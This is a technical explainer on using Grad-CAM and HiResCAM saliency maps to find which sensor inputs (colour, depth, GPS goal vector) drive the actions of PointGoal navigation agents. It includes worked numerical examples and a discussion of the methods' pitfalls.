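# Grad-CAM saliency maps for navigation agents: finding out which sensor inputs drive their actions

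## The navigation agent, its sensors and the question asked about it

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for finding which parts of an image influence a neural network's output. It began as a tool for image classifiers, where it can show which region of a photograph led a network to the label "dog". Researchers have since applied it to navigation agents, which are real or simulated robots controlled by a trained network. This network, called the policy, turns the agent's observations into a probability for each action. Grad-CAM then produces a saliency map, a picture that scores each image region by its importance to the chosen action.

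Unlike an image classifier, which works from a single image, a navigation agent also receives a position signal and carries memory from one step to the next. A saliency map of the camera image therefore covers only part of what could have caused a given turn. Interpreting the map requires knowing the agent's goal and its other inputs.

### The PointGoal task

The usual test bed is PointGoal navigation, which *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) defines as reaching a specific location given by its coordinates. In the common version, the agent starts in a building it has never been in and has no map. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (Wijmans, Essa and Batra, 2022) gives the example of a goal at (5, 2), which is five metres ahead of the starting position and two metres to the right.

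The agent has four actions. FORWARD moves it 0.25 metres, LEFT and RIGHT turn it on the spot by a fixed angle, and STOP ends the run, which is called an episode. The angle is 10 degrees in *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) and 30 degrees in *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021). To succeed in either study, the agent must call STOP within 0.2 metres of the goal. An agent that never calls STOP fails when it reaches the step limit, which is 300 in *ROBUSTNAV*. Anderson and colleagues insisted on an explicit STOP because an agent that merely wandered across the goal would otherwise count as having found it.

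Two scores summarise a set of episodes. The success rate is the share that succeed. SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues introduced, also discounts each success for detours:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k \min\left(1, \frac{L_k}{P_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $s_k$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L_k$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from start to goal, and $P_k$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent has an SPL of 0.5 if it succeeds in half its episodes by the shortest path, or if it always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

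*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL does not penalise pausing or turning on the spot, since neither lengthens the path. An agent that turns to look down a corridor therefore scores the same as one that does not, although the turn may be exactly when the camera matters. *StopWatch* (2026) objects to using the shortest path as a yardstick when the agent has to search for its goal, because taking that path requires knowing where the goal is. This objection is weaker for PointGoal, where the agent knows the goal's position and lacks only the layout of the building.

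The difficulty comes from that layout. In an empty hall the agent could walk straight to the goal, but in a furnished building a wall soon blocks the straight line, and the way round may first lead away from the goal. Wijmans and colleagues list a hand-written rule that simply follows the goal direction, and it succeeds in 23 percent of validation episodes. Better handling of obstacles helps only a little. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, wrote a program that heads straight for the goal and, on touching an obstacle, follows its edge in the shorter direction without ever getting stuck. Using a full floor plan, it reached an SPL of 0.46, against 0.59 for a trained policy that saw only depth images. On routes longer than ten metres, the program's SPL fell to 0.05 and the policy's to 0.23. These figures are evidence against walking straight at the goal. They are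 weaker evidence against the goal signal itself, since agents trained without any camera do far better than the hand-written rule.

### What the agent receives

At each step the policy typically gets four inputs. The colour image shows textures, objects and lighting. The depth image gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, so it directly shows free floor and blocked passages. Together the two form an RGB-D image. Depth cameras can fail, as they did on glass fronts and mirrors in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021), which applied Grad-CAM to a policy driving a real robot. The goal vector holds the distance and direction from the agent to its goal, and is updated as the agent moves. The fourth input is the previous action, which could help the policy detect, for instance, that a forward move has left the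 view unchanged.

Colour and depth images carry overlapping information, and giving an agent both does not always improve it. Wijmans, Essa and Batra compared agents that had colour and depth with agents that had only depth. With a simple image encoder, the agents with both scored 20 SPL points lower (on a scale of 100) in one set of scanned buildings, and with a deeper encoder about 3 points lower. They could have matched the depth-only agents by ignoring colour, but they did not learn to. A sensor can therefore influence an agent's actions and make them worse, so a high importance value does not prove that the sensor helps. An agent's label is also not always a reliable guide to its sensors, since the "RGB-D" agent in *DD-PPO* receives only depth.

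The goal vector is the input newcomers are most likely to misunderstand, because papers call it the GPS signal. A simulator computes this vector from the agent's exact position. A robot indoors can't read its exact position, and Kadian and colleagues state that no ideal GPS and compass sensor exists in reality. Their robot, a small wheeled research platform called LoCoBot, can estimate its position by adding up the movements measured by its wheel encoders and inertial sensors. With frequent stopping and starting, that estimate was off by about 40 centimetres on average, twice the success radius. So they replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner and matched the scans to the surroundings, which cut the error to about 7 centimetres.

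Sadek and colleagues also used a LoCoBot. They estimated its position with adaptive Monte Carlo localisation (AMCL), part of the open-source robot software ROS. According to ROS's *nav2 amcl* page, AMCL uses a two-dimensional laser scanner to estimate position and orientation in a known map. Sadek and colleagues exported this map from their simulator. The module that computed the policy's goal vector therefore depended on a map, although the policy never received one.

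Sadek and colleagues do not name the sensor that supplied the scans. According to Trossen Robotics' *Navigation Stack Configuration*, the manual for a later series of LoCoBots, the robot can localise itself with its depth camera alone or with the camera and a laser scanner. If the depth camera feeds the position estimate, covering the lens corrupts both the camera and position inputs to the network, and an importance value for "GPS" partly reflects the camera's influence.

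Some newer agents don't receive running updates of the goal. In *GUIDE* (2026), a legged robot receives the goal once, at the start, and the policy has to keep track of the direction internally. Comparing the image with the goal vector at each step would make little sense for such an agent, because it has no goal input after the start.

### From one observation to one action

The network in *DD-PPO* is a good example of the general design, which is still in use. *Memory Over Maps* (Zhou, Yap and colleagues, 2026) steers an agent to objects with a pretrained policy of this family. The *DD-PPO* network first halves the resolution of a 256 by 256 pixel depth image by averaging, then passes it through a convolutional encoder. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter records how strongly a certain pattern is present at each place. The grid of numbers that one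 filter produces is a feature map. Early filters tend to respond to edges, while later ones can respond to larger structures such as a doorway.

The encoder of Wijmans and colleagues ends with 128 feature maps, each 4 cells by 4. Every cell corresponds to a patch of the picture roughly 64 pixels wide, though pixels outside that patch also influence it. Grad-CAM can draw a map only because the cells keep this spatial order. The network then puts the 2,048 numbers into one list and compresses them to 512, which destroys the order.

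The network processes the goal vector separately. For the goal at (5, 2), the distance is 5.4 metres and the angle is about 22 degrees to the right. The network receives the distance and the cosine and sine of the angle, because the angle itself jumps at one heading, while its cosine and sine change smoothly. A small layer turns these three numbers into a 32-number embedding of the goal. The network encodes the previous action as another 32 numbers.

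All 576 numbers enter a recurrent layer, which combines them with the recurrent state, the numbers it has carried over from the previous step. Wijmans and colleagues use a type called LSTM; Sadek and colleagues feed 160 by 120 pixel RGB-D images into a network on the same plan with a simpler type, the GRU. From the recurrent layer's output a final layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

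$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose the logits are 2 for FORWARD, 1 for LEFT, 0 for RIGHT and −2 for STOP. The probabilities are then about 66, 24, 9 and 1 percent. Some navigation policies instead send the robot a short sequence of velocity commands, as in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), so anyone who computes a saliency map for them must first choose which number it should explain.

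Grad-CAM needs the gradient of a target score, which for a four-action agent is usually the logit of the chosen action. A gradient is how fast one number changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. If raising a feature-map cell by 0.01 raises the logit for LEFT by 0.03, the gradient of that logit with respect to that cell is 3. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all cells and all inputs, so the method takes little enough computation to run at every step of an episode.

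### What "drives the action" can mean

Success rates cannot show which sensors an agent relies on. The colour agent of Wijmans and colleagues reached the goal in 99.1 percent of validation episodes and their depth agent in 99.7 percent, although the two received entirely different images. For an agent with several sensors, Sadek and colleagues asked which type of sensor is important at what time in an episode, which region of the image the agent attends to, and why it takes a certain action at a certain moment. An importance value for each sensor, tracked over time, addresses the first question, and a saliency map addresses the second. Neither is enough for the third, because explaining why the agent took an action implies that it would have acted differently if the input had been different.

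Behind the everyday phrase "this input drives the action" stand three separate claims:

- Sensitivity: a small change in the input would change the target score. The gradient measures this.
- Contribution: the input accounts for part of the score's present value. To measure it one needs a reference input, a stand-in for "no information", and a rule for dividing the difference among the inputs.
- Causal effect: replacing the input changes the action. To measure it one has to make the replacement and run the policy again.

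They can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for LEFT is $4\min(o, 0.5) + a$. Here $o$ summarises the depth image, from 0 for a clear path to 1 for a blocked one, and $a$ is 0 when the goal lies straight ahead and grows as it lies further to the left. The logit for FORWARD is fixed at 1, and the logits for the other two actions are much lower. A box now blocks most of the view, so $o = 0.8$, and the goal is slightly to the left, so $a = 0.2$. The logit for LEFT is then 2.2, the highest of the four, so the agent turns left.

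| Input | Sensitivity of the LEFT logit | Contribution, measured against 0 | Action when the input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth image ($o$) | 0 | 2.0 | FORWARD |
| Goal vector ($a$) | 1 | 0.2 | LEFT |

Sensitivity assigns all the importance to the goal vector and none to the depth image, because the response to the box has levelled off and a slightly larger box would not change it. But the box causes the turn, since the agent would walk straight on without it. Contribution correctly credits the depth image here, but it can also differ from the causal effect. If the logit for FORWARD were 0.1 instead of 1, the depth image would still contribute 2.0 to the logit for LEFT, but the agent would turn left even without the box, because the logit for LEFT would be 0.2 and the logit for FORWARD would be 0.1.

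Sadek and colleagues use gradients because, they write, a high derivative "suggests a high impact on the decision". Inferring causal effect from sensitivity in this way is a reasonable guess where the network responds roughly in proportion to its input, but a poor one where the response has levelled off, as with the box. A causal test has its own weakness, because its result depends on the values chosen to replace the input. For example, if small values in a depth image stand for near surfaces, setting every pixel to zero gives the agent the image of a wall directly in front of the lens instead of removing the information.

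## Computing a Grad-CAM map for one action

In *Grad-CAM* (October 2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced a method that removes a restriction of the older class activation mapping (CAM). CAM works only on networks that average each feature map down to a single number and compute their output scores directly from those averages. Using it on any other network meant rebuilding and retraining that network first. In their comparison, the rebuilt image classifier mislabelled 33.4 percent of validation images, against 30.4 percent for the original. Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients instead, so it works on a trained convolutional network without changes or retraining, even if the network combines an image with other inputs. They named reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many navigation policies, as one area of use.

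Grad-CAM is still widely used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, call it arguably one of the most popular ways to explain a convolutional network after training. Its many successors, such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, mostly keep its central idea, a weighted sum of feature maps.

### From the policy's output to a heat map

For a navigation agent, the procedure explains one action at one step of an episode:

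1. Run the policy on the observation, with the goal vector, previous action and recurrent state that the agent had at that step. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$.
2. Choose a target score $y$, for example the logit of the action the agent took.
3. Compute the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, with one backward pass.
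4. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives one weight $\alpha_k$ per map.
5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
6. Set negative values to zero.
7. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

With $Z$ for the number of cells in a feature map, steps 4 to 6 are:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

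A feature map shows where a pattern is present, and its weight estimates how much the target score rises when that pattern gets stronger. A region is bright if it contains patterns that, on average, raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise, because its filters respond to larger, more meaningful structures than those of earlier layers and its cells are still arranged spatially.

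A small example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. An encoder ends in two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the target is the logit for LEFT. The first filter responds to nearby obstacles and has found one at the upper left. The second responds to chair legs and has found some at the lower right:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

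The backward pass gives these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The average gradient is 0.5 for both maps, so both weights are 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

There are no negative values to remove. The upper-left cell is brightest, so a viewer would conclude that the obstacle there contributed most to the left turn. However, the gradient at that cell is −1, which suggests that this conclusion may be wrong.

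Software usually runs a trained agent without recording the information needed to compute gradients, so the analyst has to save the inputs of each step and rerun the step with recording turned on. The procedure treats the recurrent state as fixed, so it leaves out the influence of earlier images. The same backward pass can also compute gradients with respect to the goal vector, but its three numbers have no position in the image and do not appear on the map.

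### How coarse the map is

A Grad-CAM map has only as many independent values as the chosen layer has cells. The image classifiers of Selvaraju and colleagues had 14 by 14 cells, or 196 values. Navigation encoders tend to end in far fewer cells. A policy in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021) takes images 341 pixels wide and 192 high, halves their resolution, and passes them through a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network. The resulting grid has 6 by 3 cells, consistent with a ResNet's usual reduction by a factor of 32, rounded up.

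The same arithmetic applies to the 160 by 120 pixel images in the robot study by Sadek and colleagues. Halving leaves 80 by 60 pixels, and dividing by 32 gives 2.5 by about 1.9, which rounds up to a 3 by 2 grid. Without the initial halving, the grid would be 5 by 4. Either grid is possible, because Sadek and colleagues describe their encoder as the ResNet module of a standard implementation and do not give the size of its last layer.

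| Network | Image in pixels | Cells in the last layer | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG image classifier | 224 × 224 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 |
| PointGoal policy with ResNet-18 | 341 × 192 | 6 × 3 | 57 × 64 |
| ResNet on 160 × 120, halved first | 160 × 120 | 3 × 2 | 53 × 60 |
| ResNet on 160 × 120, not halved | 160 × 120 | 5 × 4 | 32 × 30 |

Six values are enough to distinguish left from right and the upper half of the picture from the lower, but too few to distinguish a box from the table leg next to it. This is hard to see in the finished picture because bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values into smooth blobs when the map is enlarged. If the edge of a blob seems to follow the outline of a box, the match is accidental.

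An earlier layer gives a finer grid. In the network that halves the image first, going back one ResNet stage would give 5 by 4 cells, and going back two would give 10 by 8. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that their own ResNet maps became much worse at separating one class from another as they used shallower layers.

The image region that feeds into a cell has no sharp border, because filters in successive layers overlap. The ResNet-18 policy also uses group normalisation, which rescales the values at each location using averages over the whole image. Every pixel therefore influences every cell at least slightly, so a bright cell at the left of the map does not guarantee that the cause was at the left of the image.

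### Which score to explain

Selvaraju and colleagues took the gradient of a class's score before the softmax, which for a policy is the logit of an action, but they also allowed any other differentiable number. A shorter paper from the same year, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), used the logarithm of a caption's probability to find which parts of a photograph had led to the caption. It also applied the method to a network that answers questions about images. For a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, changing only the target answer from "red" to "yellow" moved the map from the hydrant's red lower part to its yellow cap.

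A policy's action probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. If the logits for FORWARD, LEFT, RIGHT and STOP are again 2, 1, 0 and −2, adding 1 to each gives 3, 2, 1 and −1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the FORWARD logit has risen, and its gradient reflects the rise. A patch of bright floor that raises all four logits equally would therefore show up on the map, even though it has no effect on what the agent does. If the training rewards depend only on the actions, they don't discourage the network from producing such shared shifts.

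Two other targets are immune to this. One is the log-probability of the action, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_a = \nabla z_a - \sum_b p_b \nabla z_b$$

where $z_b$ is the logit of action $b$ and $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the feature maps. The formula subtracts the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities, and any shift they share cancels. The other is the difference between two logits, such as $z_{\text{FORWARD}} - z_{\text{LEFT}}$, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

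The table compares the targets for the logits 2, 1, 0 and −2, when the agent goes FORWARD. Each column describes an imaginary cell of a feature map and the effect of raising its value by one unit.

| Target score | Cell that raises every logit by 1 | Cell that raises only FORWARD by 1 | Cell that raises only LEFT by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of FORWARD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of FORWARD | 0 | 0.34 | −0.24 |
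| Probability of FORWARD | 0 | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| Logit of FORWARD minus logit of LEFT | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A map of one action's logit misses any cell that affects only a competing action's logit. This matters most at obstacles. Suppose a box ahead lowers the logit for FORWARD but doesn't change the logit for LEFT, and the agent turns left as a result. The box caused the turn, but a map of the LEFT logit shows nothing there. A map of the LEFT logit minus the FORWARD logit would show the box clearly.

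The problem is milder in image classification, because a classifier's score for "dog" usually rises with the visible evidence for a dog. But an agent often takes one action because the score of another has fallen. The difference between the two logits is therefore the best target when there is an obvious alternative, such as turning instead of walking on, although it ignores anything that affects only the remaining actions. The log-probability of the action accounts for all the alternatives and is more convenient when none stands out.

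The target also does not have to belong to the action the agent took. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for labels a classifier had rejected. For one photograph it had labelled "sandbar", the map for the correct label, "volcano", still highlighted the volcano. Similarly, a map for FORWARD when the robot turned left can show which regions still supported going ahead.

### How the agent's confidence changes the gradient

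Taking the probability itself as the target brings in a further complication. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p_a = p_a(1-p_a)\left(\nabla z_a - \sum_{b \neq a}\frac{p_b}{1-p_a}\nabla z_b\right)$$

The bracket compares the gradient of the chosen action's logit with the average gradient of the other actions' logits. The factor in front depends only on the agent's confidence, and is 0.25 when $p_a$ is 0.5 but 0.0099 when $p_a$ is 0.99. An undecided agent can therefore look 25 times more sensitive to the camera than a confident one, even if the image affects their logits in the same way.

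The gradient of the log-probability has the same bracket, multiplied by $1-p_a$. This factor falls 50-fold over the same range, from 0.5 to 0.01, so taking the logarithm makes the effect stronger when $p_a$ is close to 1. The gradient of the difference between two logits has no such factor.

Within a single step, the factor is the same for every cell, so the maps of the probability and the log-probability are identical once scaled to the same maximum. The agent's confidence matters when comparing different steps. Sadek and colleagues made such a comparison by plotting accumulated gradients over an episode, and found a peak when boxes completely blocked the robot's way. They describe taking the gradient of the policy's output for the chosen action, which could mean a logit or a probability. If it was a probability, part of the peak could come from the agent's uncertainty about which action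 to take in front of the boxes.

Another of their findings counts against hesitation as the whole explanation. The factor multiplies the gradients of all inputs equally, so it should also have raised the importance of the goal vector, which they report as relatively flat. The goal vector's influence on the logits could still have fallen at the same time and cancelled the rise. Anyone repeating the study can settle this with little extra work by recording the action probabilities at each step and either dividing the gradient by $p_a(1-p_a)$ or using the difference between two logits from the start.

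The factor is a correct part of the gradient, because a small change in the image shifts an undecided agent's probabilities further than a decided agent's. But a rise in the curve is not evidence that the camera has become more important relative to the other sensors.

### How averaging loses position

In the example with the obstacle and the chair legs, the obstacle lies in a cell with a gradient of −1. Strengthening it would lower the logit for LEFT, as one would hope, since a left turn would point the robot towards it. But step 4 of the procedure averaged this −1 with the +1 of three cells in which the filter had found nothing. The resulting weight of 0.5 made the obstacle the brightest region on the map, although it counted against the action. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead, and then adding the two maps, gives

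$$\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the logit is a weighted sum of these cells plus a constant, the cells together lower the logit by 3. The values on the Grad-CAM map, however, add up to +3.

Whether averaging the gradients over a feature map loses information depends on what comes after the last convolutional layer. If the network averages each feature map before using it, the gradient is the same in every cell of the map, so nothing is lost. If the network instead flattens the feature maps into one list, each cell has a separate weight, and the gradients can differ in size and sign.

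PointGoal policies commonly flatten their feature maps before the fully connected layer, so the fault can occur in these agents. The original baseline agent in *Habitat* (2019), which introduced the simulator that Sadek and colleagues used, has three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one, with no averaging listed in between. The ResNet-18 policy with the 6 by 3 grid flattens its 114 feature maps into a list of 2,052 numbers, and the network in *DD-PPO* also flattens its maps.

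This cancellation is likely to be more common in navigation than in image classification. A dog is evidence for the label "dog" wherever it appears in a photograph, but an obstacle favours a left turn only if it is on the right, and counts against one if it is on the left. A policy that avoids obstacles well should therefore have gradients of opposite sign in different parts of the same feature map, and these cancel when Grad-CAM averages them.

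Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified the fault and proposed the cell-by-cell product as a remedy. Their method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

They proved that this map reflects how the score is calculated for a network with exactly one fully connected layer after its convolutions. The score of such a network is $y = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$, where $w^k_{ij}$ is the weight for each cell and $b$ is a constant. The gradient at each cell is its weight, so $H_{ij}$ is the amount that the cells at that position add to the score, and the values of $H$ sum to $y - b$.

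Draelos and Carin then used PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, to measure how far Grad-CAM maps are from the locations a network used. They tested two networks that end in one fully connected layer and do not average their feature maps. The mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, which follows from the proof because the HiResCAM map is the standard of comparison for these networks. The experiment shows that the gap for Grad-CAM occurs with real photographs as well as artificial examples.

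Draelos and Carin also showed people pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and label. For most labels, raters judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, by 31.8 to 29.1 percent in one network and 29.4 to 28.9 percent in the other. Grad-CAM's maps therefore looked more convincing despite being less faithful. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object is the wrong test, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks. Similarly, a map that covers the box in front of a robot matches where a human would look, but this is not evidence that the policy used the box.

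HiResCAM helps less with navigation agents than with these classifiers. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee once several fully connected layers follow the convolutions, and a PointGoal policy also has a recurrent layer among them. In any network, HiResCAM's map is still zero at a cell that the score does not depend on, because the gradient there is zero. But the gradient is also zero where a response has levelled off, so HiResCAM would miss a box that already blocks most of the view, just as Grad-CAM would. Both methods use the same gradients, so computing both maps takes very little extra computation. If the maps disagree about the brightest region, Grad-CAM's averaging has affected the result, and its map alone is not a safe basis for a conclusion.

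### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which part of the image could not influence the output. They removed the final pooling step from VGG16, a widely used image classifier, so that all 14 by 14 cells of its last convolutional layer fed directly into the first fully connected layer. They then fixed the weights from the lower nine rows of cells at zero. The upper five rows still drew on much of the image below them because the filters overlap, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent of the image, were completely cut off.

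After training, the network classified 66.5 percent of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the cut. The researchers then made two sets of 100 images, one by joining slices of real photographs and the other with an image generator. Each image showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the dead zone. An accurate map would be dark over the lower animal.

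They measured brightness in the dead zone with the ratio

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert M \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. For Grad-CAM, $\mu$ averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images. A map of uniform brightness would score about 0.49, so Grad-CAM was not blind to the cut, but it lit up a region with no influence at all. Five of its successors scored between 0.185 and 0.327, and a sixth, EigenCAM, above 0.5. HiResCAM scored exactly zero.

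The HiResCAM map was blank over 61 percent of the image because it had no brightness in any of the nine disconnected rows of cells. More than a third of the image could therefore influence the output through the overlap of the filters without appearing on the map. HiResCAM locates the cells that the score depends on, but cells correspond only approximately to pixels, and the match is even rougher on a grid of 3 by 2 cells.

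Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the network has more than 20 filters and no access to the lower half of its feature maps, the expected Grad-CAM value is still above zero wherever the image is not black, and their lower bound on that value grows with the strength of the image signal there. The theorem is weaker evidence for concern than the experiment on the trained VGG network, because it concerns untrained weights, which are as likely to be negative as positive. The sum at any cell is therefore also equally likely to be positive or negative, and removing the negative values leaves a positive average everywhere. The experiment has limits too, since VGG is an image classifier with a deliberately built wall, and an ordinary policy is unlikely to have a region with weights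 of exactly zero.

Some evidence does support Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time and recorded how much the score fell. These falls correlated better with maps from a variant called Guided Grad-CAM (rank correlation 0.261) than with those from an earlier gradient method (0.168). But Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a detailed picture of pixel gradients, and according to Draelos and Carin, later tests found that it produces convincing pictures even after a network's weights are replaced with random ones. Plain Grad-CAM passed the same tests, as both they and Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. Passing shows that its maps depend on what the network has learned, but not that they correctly show where the network got its information.

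### Settings that a report must state

Two people can apply Grad-CAM to the same step of the same episode and get different maps. Much of the difference comes from their choice of target score and layer, and the rest comes from how they carry out the final steps of the procedure.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because, in a classifier, these are likely to belong to other classes, and keeping them made the maps locate objects less accurately. For an agent, negative values are often interesting because they mark the regions that count against an action. Feature maps usually contain no negative numbers, so if all the weights $\alpha_k$ are negative, removing negative values leaves a map of zeros. A reader might then think the camera was irrelevant, when everything in view counted against the action. Showing positive and negative values in different colours avoids this.

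Analysts commonly scale each Grad-CAM map so that its values run from 0 to 1, which can make a weak influence look strong. A map with the values 2 and 1 then looks the same as one with the values 0.002 and 0.001, and every step of an episode has a region of full brightness, however little the image affected the score. Scaling maps individually works for finding the important region in one image. To compare steps, the analyst needs one scale for the whole episode, or at least the largest unscaled value printed next to each map.

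Sadek and colleagues specify the action and the layer, the last convolutional one. In their description of the method, which they call simplified, they don't say whether the target was a logit or a probability, what they did with negative values, or how they scaled the maps. They also write of overlaying the gradient on the image, but don't mention the multiplication by the feature maps. A complete statement could be as short as "gradient of the LEFT logit minus the FORWARD logit, at the encoder's last convolutional layer (3 by 2 cells), with negative values in blue, and all maps divided by the largest absolute value in the episode."

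## Comparing the importance of colour, depth and GPS

A Grad-CAM map can show that the left half of the camera image mattered more than the right half, but not whether the camera mattered more than the GPS signal, which enters the network as a goal vector and has no feature maps. The map also cannot separate colour from depth if both images pass through the same encoder. Comparing sensors requires other measurements, and the right ones depend on where the inputs join in the network.

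### Stacked and separate encoders

Many policies stack colour and depth into one image with four channels (red, green, blue and depth) and pass it through a single encoder. The mixing starts in the first convolutional layer, where the response of a filter at one place is

$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{c \in \{R,G,B,D\}} w_c \cdot x_c + b\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the patch of channel $c$ under the filter, $w_c$ holds the filter's weights for that channel, and $b$ is a constant. Colour and depth are still distinct terms inside the bracket, but they generally can't be separated once the layer has replaced negative sums with zero.

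Suppose a hypothetical filter responds with $\max(0, e_c + e_d - 1)$, where $e_c$ and $e_d$ are the strengths of an edge at the same place in the colour and depth images. If both are 0.8, the response is 0.6. If either edge is missing, the response is zero. The whole response depends on each input, so dividing it between colour and depth requires a convention.

In the robot study, Sadek and colleagues write that the saliency of the depth image peaked when boxes blocked the robot. But they took their gradients at the end of an encoder that colour and depth share, and they don't mention a separate calculation for each channel. Without one, their curve measures the importance of the camera as a whole. Depth plausibly caused the peak, but colour could have too, since cardboard boxes also stand out in colour.

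To separate colour from depth when both are stacked as input channels of one encoder, an analyst can follow the gradient past the feature maps to the pixels. Summing the absolute gradients over each channel's pixels gives one number for depth and three for colour. If the colour and depth images have separate encoders, each has its own last convolutional layer and its own Grad-CAM map. The analyst then has to put the two maps on the same scale to compare them.

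Comparing gradients at the layer where the inputs join makes it possible to include the goal vector. In the *DD-PPO* network, this layer has 512 gradients for the depth image, 32 for the goal vector and 32 for the previous action.

| Design | Grad-CAM maps | Colour against depth | Camera against goal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder | One for both images | Gradients per input channel | Gradients where the inputs join |
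| Separate encoders | One per image | Gradients where the inputs join | Gradients where the inputs join |

A more elaborate method, from *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, tracks each sensor's contribution through every layer of trained self-driving networks that combine camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). These networks recognise the surroundings but do not choose actions, so the method would still need testing on a navigation policy.

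Separate encoders make the measurement easier, but they don't ensure that the policy learns to use both inputs. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) examines robot arms whose policies have one encoder for the camera and another for proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position and joints. During training, these policies came to favour the compact proprioceptive signal, which reduced the training error quickly, and they learned less from vision as a result. A goal vector is similarly compact, so if a navigation policy shows low camera importance, the measurement may be correct and the cause may be a similar problem in training.

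### A flat GPS curve

An invented policy with two inputs shows what gradients can and cannot reveal about sensors. Its logit for RIGHT is

$$y = 3\theta + 4\max(0,\ o - 0.5)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the goal in radians, positive to the right, and $o$ is the share of the left half of the view that is blocked, as measured by the depth camera. The logit for FORWARD is always 1, and the other two logits are lower. The table compares two moments in an episode.

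| | Open view, goal to the right | Blocked view, goal almost ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Goal direction $\theta$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Blocked share $o$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Goal term $3\theta$ | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Depth term | 0 | 1.6 |
| Logit for RIGHT | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Gradient for $\theta$ | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient for $o$ | 0 | 4 |

The agent turns right both times. With the open view, it turns because of the goal direction. If the goal were straight ahead, the logit for RIGHT would be 0 and the agent would go forward. With the blocked view, it turns because of the obstacle, since the logit for RIGHT would be only 0.3 without it.

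An importance curve made from these gradients would stay at 3 for GPS and rise from 0 to 4 for depth. Sadek and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their robot. In the invented policy, the contribution of GPS falls from 2.4 to 0.3 while its gradient stays the same. A flat GPS curve therefore doesn't show that GPS plays a steady background role and that depth takes over at important moments, since GPS alone could have determined the first action.

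### Units and scaling

The heights of the two curves depend on the units of the inputs. If the same policy received the goal direction in degrees instead of radians, the weight on that input would be $3\pi/180$, or about 0.052, and the policy would behave the same way. But with the view blocked, the depth gradient would be 76 times the GPS gradient, instead of 1.3 times. If the direction stayed in radians and the blocked share were given in percent, the GPS gradient would be 75 times the depth gradient.

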